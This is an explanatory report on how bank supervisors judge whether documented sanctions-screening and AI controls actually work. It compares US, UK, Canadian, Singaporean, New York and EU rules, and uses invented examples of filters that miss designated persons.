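# When AI compliance documentation diverges from operational safety in regulated finance

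## How a control can exist without working

Banks, insurers and payment firms use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, which payments look criminal and which customers the law forbids them to serve. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee these firms, expect them to control these systems and to show that they do. The information supervisors use to judge this is called supervisory evidence. It includes policies, test results, interviews, figures on outcomes, and attestations, which are signed statements by a firm or its managers that they meet a requirement. Most of this evidence consists of documents, which can be accurate even when the system behind them fails. For years, Starling Bank, a British online bank, checked its customers against only a fraction of the official sanctions list.

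The problem of how a supervisor can tell whether a documented control works is older than AI, and most of the failures on public record involve conventional software. It matters for AI because banks are now giving parts of the same work to AI systems and must satisfy the same supervisors about them.

### Controls, models and two kinds of effectiveness

A control is a process or system meant to prevent or detect a specific harm, such as a payment to a sanctioned person. It may be a clerk with a checklist, software, or both in sequence.

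Some controls contain a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This definition includes credit scores but excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which plans and takes steps towards a goal, because both are new and changing fast. A screening tool can therefore be an important control without being a model in this sense. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, lets each bank decide whether to put its screening software forward for consideration as a model.

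Model risk is the potential for financial harm from using models, and it can be high even for a sound model if people misuse it. Model risk management is a bank's rules for building, checking, using and monitoring models so that their errors do not cause harm. Its central check is validation, in which people independent of a model's developers assess whether the model is sound and fit for its use. The Federal Reserve describes validation as reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with later outcomes, and monitoring its performance over time. Comparing outputs with outcomes works well for lending, because the bank can see which borrowers default, but it works less well for sanctions screening, because the bank may never learn that its software missed a sanctioned customer.

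*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. It concerns controls over financial reporting, so it applies to screening only by analogy. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people ran it as described. Its operation is effective if it is "operating as designed". This second test is too narrow for a bank supervisor. If a filter cannot recognise a respelled name and staff run it faithfully every night, it is operating as designed, and an auditor would have to catch the fault when examining the design. For a supervisor, operating effectiveness has to mean that the control achieves its purpose in daily use, on the names and payments it actually processes. A control that exists, runs and has its documents in order, but fails that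 test, is a present but ineffective control.

The standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they provide, from least to most: asking staff about it, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough. The PCAOB adds that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. A single missed name can expose a bad rule even after a hundred correct alerts, because those alerts provide little evidence about names nobody tried.

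### How sanctions screening works

Sanctions screening compares customers and payments with official lists of people and organisations that firms may not deal with. Anyone or anything on such a list, including a ship, is called a designated person. Banks screen customers when they open an account and periodically afterwards, and screen payments before the money moves. The process has seven steps.

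Sanctions screening starts when a bank loads the official lists, often through a vendor that merges and reformats them. The bank may add names from its own investigations. Speed matters because a new designation can take effect at once. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on assessments of more than 150 firms since February 2022. It reports that about two-thirds of the firms the FCA looked at in its proactive work said they loaded updates within a day.

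Software next cleans the names in both the list and the bank's own records by stripping titles, splitting names into fields and converting other alphabets. Fuzzy matching then scores how similar two names are, so that spelling variants can still raise an alert. One simple method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from one. If the list includes a designated person called Viktor Hald (an invented example), a customer recorded as "Victor Hald" differs by one character in eleven and scores 91 out of 100. A customer recorded as "Dr Viktor Hald" scores only 79, even though the name is exactly right, because the title adds three characters (two letters and a space) to make fourteen.

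The fourth step is the threshold, the score at which the system flags a name. At 85, it flags Victor but misses Dr Viktor. Commercial products use richer methods, including comparison by sound, but the FCA still found systems in which titles and suffixes pushed scores below the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more variants but also produces more false positives, which are alerts about innocent people with similar names.

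A score above the threshold produces an alert for human review. An analyst compares dates of birth, addresses and other details, then closes the alert or escalates it, and many banks require a second person to approve the decision. Finally, the bank blocks the payment or freezes the account. A control can fall short even at this last step. In one FCA case, staff at a retail bank knew that a customer was subject to an asset freeze and put a marker on the account, but did not cancel the products attached to it. A debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through.

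The Wolfsberg Group says sanctions screening can never detect every risk, because a string of text can change in so many ways and keep its meaning. It also advises banks that they need not screen "weak aliases", such as nicknames, very short names and names containing digits, because these produce mostly false alerts. The FCA found systems that excluded one-word names and names with digits by default, and in several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why certain kinds of name had failed to produce an alert. So one bank may have chosen an exclusion after weighing what it would miss, while another may have inherited the same exclusion without anyone there considering it.

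### Where AI enters the chain

FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* (2026) says that firms have for decades used predictive AI, which derives its rules from past examples, to detect fraud and to monitor transactions, that is, to search payments automatically for signs of money laundering or other crime. Sanctions teams have adopted it more slowly, it says, because they must be able to explain each decision. FTI, a consultancy with an interest in adoption, describes several specific uses. Language models, which read and write text, can tidy the free-text fields of payment messages before matching. Predictive models trained on analysts' past decisions can score alerts by risk or propose closing them. AI agents could send low-risk alerts for automatic closure, look up missing information on others and pass the difficult ones to people, though FTI said in February 2026 that adoption of agents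 was still at an early stage.

AI has gone further elsewhere in the bank. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) lists credit decisions, transaction monitoring and trading among the functions where it is used in Britain. The New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) reported that some of the largest institutions had invested heavily in AI to combat money laundering, while most smaller ones had not, partly because they did not know how much credit they would get from supervisors for it.

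A model trained on past alerts has no examples of the matches the filter missed, because those names never raised an alert. If analysts wrongly closed some true matches, the model learns those closures as correct answers. A model's answers can also get worse because the customers have changed or a supplier has altered the underlying model, while still arriving on time and in the right format. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is running will report it as healthy.

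Older software has a milder form of the same problem. The PCAOB lets auditors skip the yearly retest of a fully automated control if they verify that the program has not changed and that controls over program changes and access still work. It warns that these controls may depend on files, tables and parameters outside the program. In screening, nearly everything of interest is in that outside data. The list and the customers change constantly while the program stays the same.

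### Four places to fail

Present but ineffective screening controls fail in four ways, which differ in where the true match gets lost.

| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage failure | The control never looks at some of the people, payments or list entries it should | A bank screens account holders but not the people whom they authorise to sign |
| Data failure | Records vanish or change before they reach the control | A nightly file transfer cuts every surname to ten letters |
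| Detection failure | The right record reaches the control, which does not flag it | The filter treats "Yevgeny" and "Evgenii" as different names |
| Response failure | The control raises an alert that people or later systems do not act on properly | An analyst closes a true match because the customer's date of birth is missing |

The FCA found instances of each. Excluding one-word names by default is a coverage failure when a designated person has such a name. At a wholesale bank, a broken data feed between internal systems left some transactions unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring did not detect the gap, and the bank found it only in a later internal review. A retail bank processed payments after a sanctions target's designation because its sound and spelling rules were too weak to match legitimate variants of the name. At another wholesale bank, analysts under pressure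 to meet internal targets skipped the mandatory escalation procedure and let through salary payments linked to designated persons' ships. The FCA attributes none of these failures to AI.

AI could cause the same failures in new ways. A language model that tidies payment messages might mistake a rare surname for a typo and replace it with a common one, which would be a data failure. An agent that closes a true match commits a response failure, just as a hurried analyst does. The distinction matters because each type needs a different remedy; better matching, for example, doesn't help if the name never reached the screening system.

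Only response failures reliably leave a trace in the alert records. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert, it stays on file and a second reviewer can reopen it. Coverage, data and detection failures produce no alert to reopen.

### Fifty matches, forty-five alerts

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, 50 of whom are designated persons, though nobody at the bank knows that number. The screening system raises 10,000 alerts, each about a different customer. Analysts review every alert on time and without mistakes. They confirm 45 true matches, and the bank freezes those customers' accounts the same day.

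| Figure | Value | Can the bank work it out from its alert records? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 10,000 | Yes |
| Alerts reviewed on time | 100% | Yes |
| True matches confirmed | 45 | Yes |
| False positives | 9,955 | Yes |
| Designated persons among customers | 50 | No |
| Designated persons missed | 5 | No |
| Detection rate | 90% | No |

The monthly report to management contains the first four rows. Every figure is correct, there is no backlog, and the bank has caught 45 designated persons. The last three rows, which show whether the control works, appear nowhere. To calculate the detection rate, which is the share of true cases that a control flags, the bank would need to know how many true cases there were, but it learns of one only when the system raises an alert. The five missed customers are among the 990,000 who triggered no alert, and a reviewer who examined 10,000 of those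 at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one.

The bank can make the control worse by trying to improve it. Suppose it raises the threshold to reduce its analysts' workload, and alerts fall to 6,000 and true matches to 30. The detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, but the share of alerts that prove true rises from 0.45% to 0.50%. Reviews are still on time and cost less, and a manager could attribute the drop in true matches to fewer sanctioned people seeking accounts.

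Real reports resemble the invented one. The FCA says firms commonly track true matches and false positives and report them to senior management. But among firms using automated or repeat screening, 95% had identified no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had identified none among the payments they screened. Many of these firms may have no designated customers. However, a firm with a broken filter would file the same report, so a supervisor could not use it to distinguish between the two.

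In accounting, PCAOB rules bar auditors from inferring that a control is effective because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly. In screening, even a direct test can mislead. If a tester reruns the invented bank's filter on the same customers, it raises the same 10,000 alerts and misses the same five people, which shows only that the filter is consistent. To find the misses, the tester needs a planted test, which uses cases whose right answer is known in advance, such as altered versions of names on the list, and counts how many the system flags. This gives a detection rate only for the kinds of name the tester included. If the tester enters the names directly into the filter, the test will not reveal a broken data feed upstream.

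### Who checks the control

Banks divide responsibility for controls among three lines of defence. *AML and CFT in banking*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how this works for money laundering. The first line is the business units, which deal with customers and must identify and manage the risks those customers bring. The second is chiefly the compliance function and the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work. For models, the risk staff who validate them usually belong to the second line too. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board or its audit committee. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, audit judges whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but it generally does not repeat a validation.

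At the invented bank, all three lines could do this work honestly and still miss the problem. The business units collect customers' details and act on alerts, compliance reads the monthly report and sees no backlog, and audit samples closed alerts and finds each decision justified. Because all three are looking at alerts, no one's job covers the five missed customers unless someone is assigned to test the filter with known names. Outsourcing can make this worse, and the FCA found firms that relied on vendors' assurances and did too little testing of their own.

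Public supervisors sit above the three lines. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks and shares federal bank supervision with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve. State agencies also supervise banks, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new model guidance on behalf of all three federal bank supervisors. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the FCA supervises their conduct and their defences against financial crime. The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation enforces financial sanctions. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks and national authorities supervise the rest,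 while member states enforce EU sanctions.

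## What bank supervisors ask to see

None of these authorities can rerun every control at every bank. They rely mostly on what the bank gives them, so their rules also specify the evidence a bank must be able to produce. Some of this evidence is descriptive, such as a policy or an inventory of systems, and proves only that someone wrote it. Test results record how a control behaved on particular cases. In an attestation, a manager signs a conclusion, which gives that manager a reason to check it first. A bank with a broken name-screening filter can still supply an accurate description and an honest attestation, but the filter will fail a test that includes the kind of name it misses.

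### The 2011 guidance

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It defined a model as a quantitative way of turning input data into numerical estimates. The theories and techniques behind it could be statistical, economic, financial or mathematical. The inputs could come entirely from human judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. A name-matching filter fits this definition fairly well, because it compares names with a mathematical technique and produces a score. But a bank could argue that a similarity score does not estimate anything, and the agencies left each bank to decide whether its filter was a model.

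The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need a reason to find faults, so they should not have built the model or stand to gain from its launch. They also need the technical skill to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. An examiner can judge incentives from an organisation chart and competence from staff records. Influence is harder to judge because the best evidence of it is a model that changed after someone objected.

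Suppose a reviewer reports that a filter scores "Dr Viktor Hald" below the alert threshold, and the operations team files the report without changing the filter. The bank can show an examiner a written finding from an independent, qualified reviewer, but the filter still misses the name. A review with no findings is even harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the reviewer may have lacked the skill to find a flaw or the nerve to report it.

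SR 11-7 divided validation into ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and an evaluation of conceptual soundness. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the theory, data and assumptions behind a model and the tests its developers ran. They may also change an input slightly to see whether the output changes as it should. For a screening filter, they could add a title to a name or swap a letter in it, then record how far the score falls.

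Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. It includes process verification, which checks that the inputs are accurate and complete and that every component works as its developers intended. It also includes benchmarking, which compares the model's output with another model's. For example, a bank could run its customers through a second vendor's filter and investigate every name that only one filter flagged. This is one of the few ways to find missed matches without knowing the right answers in advance, though it won't find matches that both filters miss.

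Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, in which validators make this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A credit model that predicts a 2% default rate among 10,000 borrowers implies 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so chance alone would seldom move the count outside the range from 172 to 228. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which widens the range. A count of 350 would still be strong evidence against the model, however good its documentation.

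Screening produces no such count, so a sanctions team has to create its own outcomes by planting test names. The 2011 guidance did not specifically call for this. A bank could satisfy much of it by reviewing the matching theory and checking monthly that the software was running.

The guidance also asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one in enough detail for an outsider to understand how it works and what its limits are, and review each at least once a year. For a vendor's product, banks were expected to obtain evidence of how the vendor built and tested it, then check its performance on their own business. The bank or its suppliers produce almost all of this evidence. The guidance was never legally binding, but an examiner who found the evidence inadequate could write a criticism that the bank then had to answer.

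### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) presents it as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

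| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and techniques | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Software that follows fixed rules | Depends on how the bank reads the definition | Excluded if no such theory underlies it |
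| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks concerned | Most banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Criticism for falling short | Possible | None |
| Systems against money laundering | A 2021 statement explained how the guidance applied | The agencies withdrew the statement |

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still need the guidance if it has many models or complex ones, or if its business goes beyond what community banks traditionally do. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

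The OCC's bulletin states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who finds that a large bank has never validated its main credit model now needs another reason to object, such as a breach of law or a danger to the bank's soundness. The OCC also withdrew the handbook booklet that had given its examiners detailed procedures for reviewing model risk.

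SR 26-2 keeps much of the older method. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, it retains the three components of validation, allows more flexibility over where validators sit in the organisation, and sets stronger expectations for banks that buy models from vendors. The flexibility could weaken effective challenge, since a validator who reports to the developers' manager has less reason to find fault. The stronger expectations on vendor models should help with screening, where the FCA found firms relying on their suppliers' assurances.

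### Whether a sanctions filter is still a model

For screening, the most important edit may be the removal of the word "mathematical". The simple matching method described earlier, which counts differing letters, is mathematical, but it is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and it always gives the same two names the same score. A bank could reasonably have called it a model under the 2011 wording, but it probably is not one under the new wording.

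A single screening chain can therefore contain some parts that meet the April definition and others that do not. The table applies the definition to the parts that a bank might use.

| Part of the chain | Likely position under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name match | Outside | Fixed rule |
| Score based on differing letters | Probably outside | Arithmetic on letters |
| Matching software that learns from past matches | Inside, if complex | Statistical method |
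| Predictive model that ranks alerts | Inside, if complex | Statistical method |
| Language model that tidies payment messages | Outside | Generative AI |
| Agent that closes alerts | Outside | Agentic AI |

A bank may choose to validate any of these, but a bank that only follows the guidance could end up validating just the model that ranks alerts. The validator could correctly find that this model ranks them well. But the bank would not have applied the same scrutiny to the filter that decides which names become alerts, or to the language model, which may change some names before they reach the filter.

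There is a reasonable case for leaving fixed rules out of model risk management. Validation was developed for statistical estimates, and its questions about theory and uncertainty are a poor fit for a lookup table. Software engineers have better ways to test a fixed rule, such as writing down what it should do, running cases through it and comparing the results with what they wrote. But leaving a tool out of model risk management does not ensure that anyone tests it as software. In some banks, validation may have been the only process that required someone outside the sanctions team to look at the threshold and ask who had chosen it.

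The withdrawal of the 2021 statement adds to the uncertainty because banks now have only the general definition of a model to work from. In the statement, the agencies had said that model risk guidance could apply to banks' anti-money-laundering systems but that banks need not treat every such system as a model. For instance, a simple report of all transfers above a set amount might not be one. The agencies asked at the same time for comments on how the guidance should apply to sanctions systems.

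Under US sanctions law, a bank can still be liable for a prohibited payment even if it acted in good faith, and federal rules against money laundering still require independent testing of its programme. The manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the US banking agencies coordinate their examinations, also includes procedures for examining the sanctions filter. Examiners should check whether the bank runs all its databases against the sanctions list. If they have any doubt about the filter, they should enter names identical or similar to recent additions to the list and see whether it flags them.

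That is a planted test, and it gives better evidence about detection than most validation files. But an examiner needs a doubt to prompt it. The hypothetical bank that missed five designated customers had no backlog and no errors in its reports, so an examiner reading them would have had little reason to try the test.

### Questions about AI before there was a standard

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, so their examiners had no written standard for these systems when they asked banks about them. According to an unnamed source in The Daily Record (2026) in June, AI was part of every bank examination and was discussed both in writing and in person. Regulators were trying to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing anything.

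The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that this freedom was narrower than it looked, because a bank would still have to tell examiners how it monitored and tested its generative AI and what its effective challenge consisted of. The piece recalled that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit before their accounting scandals. But WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud there by going into the ledgers.

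The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have. A request for information only collects comments, so it would not by itself set a standard for what examiners should accept as proof that an AI agent works.

State supervisors were the first to give examiners more detailed guidance. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group of the state agencies, announced an AI Supervisory Framework for examinations of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The framework gives their examiners risk tiers, questions to ask and documents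 to request.

Asking for inventories can reveal AI that a bank does not know it has. A firm that says it uses no AI may still have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). An ordinary software update may have introduced AI, or staff may have used unapproved tools. An inventory only describes a bank's systems, but it has to come before testing because nobody will test a system that is missing from it. Examiners can also learn more by comparing several inventories than by reading one, since the vendor list may include a product that the bank never declared as AI.

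### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for examiners who review AI at national banks. The title follows an executive order of that autumn and refers to ordinary AI. The OCC states that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The table's last column gives examples of evidence that would fit each pillar, drawn partly from the summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

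| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A statement of permitted uses, data and actions |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | A risk rating for each use |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Records of human approval, limits on access |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Named owners, monitoring reports |
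| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Tests of shutdown and fallback arrangements |
| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Test results, audit findings |

The assurance pillar comes closest to addressing operating effectiveness. It covers evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", and it groups testing with documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge. How broad, rigorous, frequent and independent the testing should be may depend on how much the use matters. A bank may document what a system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Testers can then check the system against that record. For example, if the bank has written that an agent may close an alert only when the dates of birth differ, an auditor can count the alerts it closed when they did not differ.

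Under the monitoring component, banks may look at both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Looking at both is essential for screening, because average accuracy can favor a filter that catches no one. The invented bank's filter raised 9,955 false alerts and missed five of the 50 designated persons among a million customers, so it classified about 99.0% of customers correctly. A filter that never raised an alert would miss all 50 but classify 99.995% correctly.

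The OCC also distinguishes a person who approves each action before it happens from one who watches the system and can step in. The person watching should be able to intervene in practice. If an agent closes 6,000 alerts in an eight-hour day, that person has 4.8 seconds for each. A timing test would show that there was hardly any human oversight in that case, although it would appear on an organisation chart.

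The April guidance, SR 26-2, uses complexity to decide what counts as a model, while in its November framework the OCC tells examiners to look at consequences. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, a plain screening filter that can stop or release payments would rank among the higher risks. But the framework concerns AI, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI, so a conventional filter that is too simple for the April guidance may also fall outside the November framework.

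Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that banks need not assess themselves against it. The framework requires no particular test or minimum detection rate. Still, banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A compliance officer who knows the framework will probably prepare documentation to match it. That may lead the bank to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, or it may only improve the documentation.

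### Britain, Canada, Singapore and New York

The EU AI Act relies on conformity assessment, in which the provider of a high-risk AI system shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other authorities have stayed closer to model risk management.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority applies supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to offset weaknesses. It differs from the American guidance on fixed rules in that banks should consider applying the relevant parts of their framework to complex decision rules that are not models but materially affect business decisions. A sanctions filter could easily qualify. Banks also assess themselves against the principles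 every year. The self-assessment is descriptive, but the validation files behind it should contain test results.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning by name, as well as methods that process data using judgement, so it covers more than SR 26-2. Each model gets a risk rating that determines how much independent review and monitoring it needs.

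The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover generative AI and agents, which the American guidance leaves out, and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their use of AI. A firm would list its AI systems, rate each by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and then test, review and monitor it according to that rating. The guidelines would not cover a fixed-rule filter unless the firm treated it as AI.

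New York's Part 504 is older and more specific than any of these. The state's Department of Financial Services adopted it in 2016 for the banks and money transmitters it regulates. It covers transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering, whether or not the software counts as a model. A firm must identify every source of relevant data and check that the data are accurate, complete and transferred intact to the monitoring and filtering systems. It must also test the filter end to end before and after it goes live, including the matching logic and threshold settings where relevant, and keep analysing the filter's performance.

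Each year, however, the Department receives an attestation. The board or a senior officer certifies by 15 April that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years in case the Department asks for them. The 2015 draft required the chief compliance officer to sign and threatened criminal penalties for a false certification, but the final rule dropped that explicit threat. Part 504 requires tests but sets no detection rate, and the firm chooses the test cases. A director could therefore honestly sign for a filter that misses respelled names if no one had tested it on them.

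| Text | Does it reach a fixed-rule filter? | Must the firm test? | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Probably not | Guidance recommends it | Validation files, on request |
| OCC framework | Only if the filter counts as AI | At the bank's discretion | Whatever the examiner requests |
| SS1/23 | Possibly, if complex and material | Yes, as a supervisory expectation | Self-assessment and files, on request |
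| E-23 | Probably | Yes, as a supervisory expectation | Model records, on request |
| Singapore's guidelines | Only if the filter counts as AI | Yes, under the proposal | AI records, on request |
| Part 504 | Yes | Yes, by law | Yearly attestation, and test records on request |

### Which evidence would expose which failure

A bank can find a coverage failure by comparing the number of people and payments it should screen with the number its filter received. Part 504 requires the first half of this comparison by making a firm identify all its data sources, and process verification under the model guidance should supply the rest. Suppose the invented bank has a million customers and 40,000 other people authorised to sign for them, but the filter's log contains only a million names. Comparing the figures would reveal the 40,000 missing names, which testing the filter would miss because it correctly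 handles every name it gets. The sanctions list needs the same comparison, entry by entry.

Counting records can miss a data failure. If a nightly transfer cuts surnames to ten letters, the number of records stays the same. To catch this, the bank has to compare the field contents at both ends, or put a long surname in the customer database and follow it through to the filter. Part 504 covers this too, with its checks on data transfer and its end-to-end tests.

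The useful evidence of a detection failure is a test that plants altered names. An evaluation of conceptual soundness might also expose the failure, if the validator asks how a title or a different spelling changes the score. A planted test with too few names can miss it. A filter with a true detection rate of 90% will catch all of 20 randomly chosen test names about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ = 0.12), but all of 50 only about 0.5% of the time. None of the texts compared above specifies how many names to use, so a firm can comply with a test too small to be informative.

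Reviewers find response failures by reopening a sample of closed alerts. Internal audit, which nearly every text requires or recommends, is well placed to do this. When an AI agent closes an alert, the bank also needs to record the information available to the agent at the time, since the underlying system may change before the review.

Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, argued for records of this kind in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies. It warned that policies and committee minutes may satisfy an institution's own processes without letting a supervisor test whether a control operated when a particular decision was made. It wrote that under earlier governance regimes, too, "compliance can succeed on paper while failing in operation". It proposed a standard, time-stamped record that a supervisor could trace.

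Such a record would help with response failures and some data failures, but much less with detection failures. If a filter compares "Dr Viktor Hald" with the list and misses the match, the bank will still have a sanctioned customer, even though the log accurately shows when the check took place, which list it used and what it returned.

### The dispute over examiners' powers

The promise not to criticise banks over the April guidance is part of a broader change in American supervision. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit their formal warnings, called matters requiring attention, to practices that might materially harm a bank's financial condition or the deposit insurance fund, and to actual violations of banking law. That autumn the Federal Reserve told its examiners to put material financial risks first and not to devote excessive attention to processes, procedures and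 documentation. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

Supporters of the limits can point to Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. On their reading, examiners had written so much about governance and process that the risk from rising interest rates received too little attention. The argument also has some force for automated controls, because the easiest response to criticism of a bank's documentation is more documentation. A sanctions team that spends a month rewriting its policies to fit a template has less time to find out which names its filter misses.

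The same review also supports the opposite conclusion, because it found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they already knew about. This suggests that the problem was weak enforcement more than poor focus. Michael Barr, who led the review and held Bowman's post before her, has warned that weaker supervision makes it harder to act before problems grow.

An OCC (2024) speech describes a case where early pressure may have worked. Examiners had pushed banks for years over old systems, postponed maintenance and underinvestment. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024, banks held up relatively well, and the OCC gave its earlier efforts part of the credit. As of August 2024, 33% of the large banks it supervised still had a poor rating for information technology, against about 3.8% of all the institutions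 it supervised. The speech is weak evidence that the pressure worked, because the agency is praising its own work and nobody can know how the banks would have done without the pressure. But the case does illustrate the kind of defect at issue, which does a bank little harm until a system fails.

A bank with $100 billion in assets could miss five designated customers in its sanctions screening for years without any visible effect on its balance sheet, so a test of material financial harm would not catch the problem. Under the October proposal, examiners could still act on a violation of law, but they would first have to establish one. An untested screening filter may point to a deficient compliance programme, but it does not prove that a prohibited payment went through.

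Both camps use "process" to cover very different findings. One examiner may object that a policy has no date for its next review, and another that nobody has ever tested the filter with a misspelled name. Dropping the first objection would do little harm, but dropping the second would remove a reason to run a test that might show the filter fails. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely. If examiners use the time saved on documents to enter test names themselves, the limits could improve supervision of these controls, because a finding is hard to dismiss as paperwork when the examiner has seen the filter miss a listed name.

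## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 moves much of the checking of AI systems to before launch, as EU law already does for lifts and medical devices, whereas American bank examiners usually look at systems already in use. Before selling or starting to use a high-risk AI system, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The company that develops the system, or markets it under its own name, is the provider, and a company that uses it is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit score is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's scope article, under which providers outside the Union must also comply if they put systems on its market.

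### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and two of them concern finance. One is judging the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left both entries unchanged.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows which systems the Commission would classify as high-risk. National authorities are likely to start from the draft, although it is not law. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The table applies the draft to common financial systems.

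| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes | Judges a person's creditworthiness |
| Credit score for companies | No | Does not judge natural persons |
| Loan pricing, separate from the credit score | No | Sets a price only |
| Model used only to calculate the bank's capital | No | Plays no part in lending decisions |
| Life or health insurance pricing | Yes | Annex III names it |
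| Motor or home insurance pricing | No | Annex III omits it |
| Handling of health insurance claims | No | Comes after the decision to insure |
| Detection of forged payslips in loan applications | No | Fraud exception |
| Anti-money-laundering monitoring | No, unless the bank also uses it to judge creditworthiness | Annex III omits it |
| Sanctions screening | No, with the same proviso | Annex III omits it |

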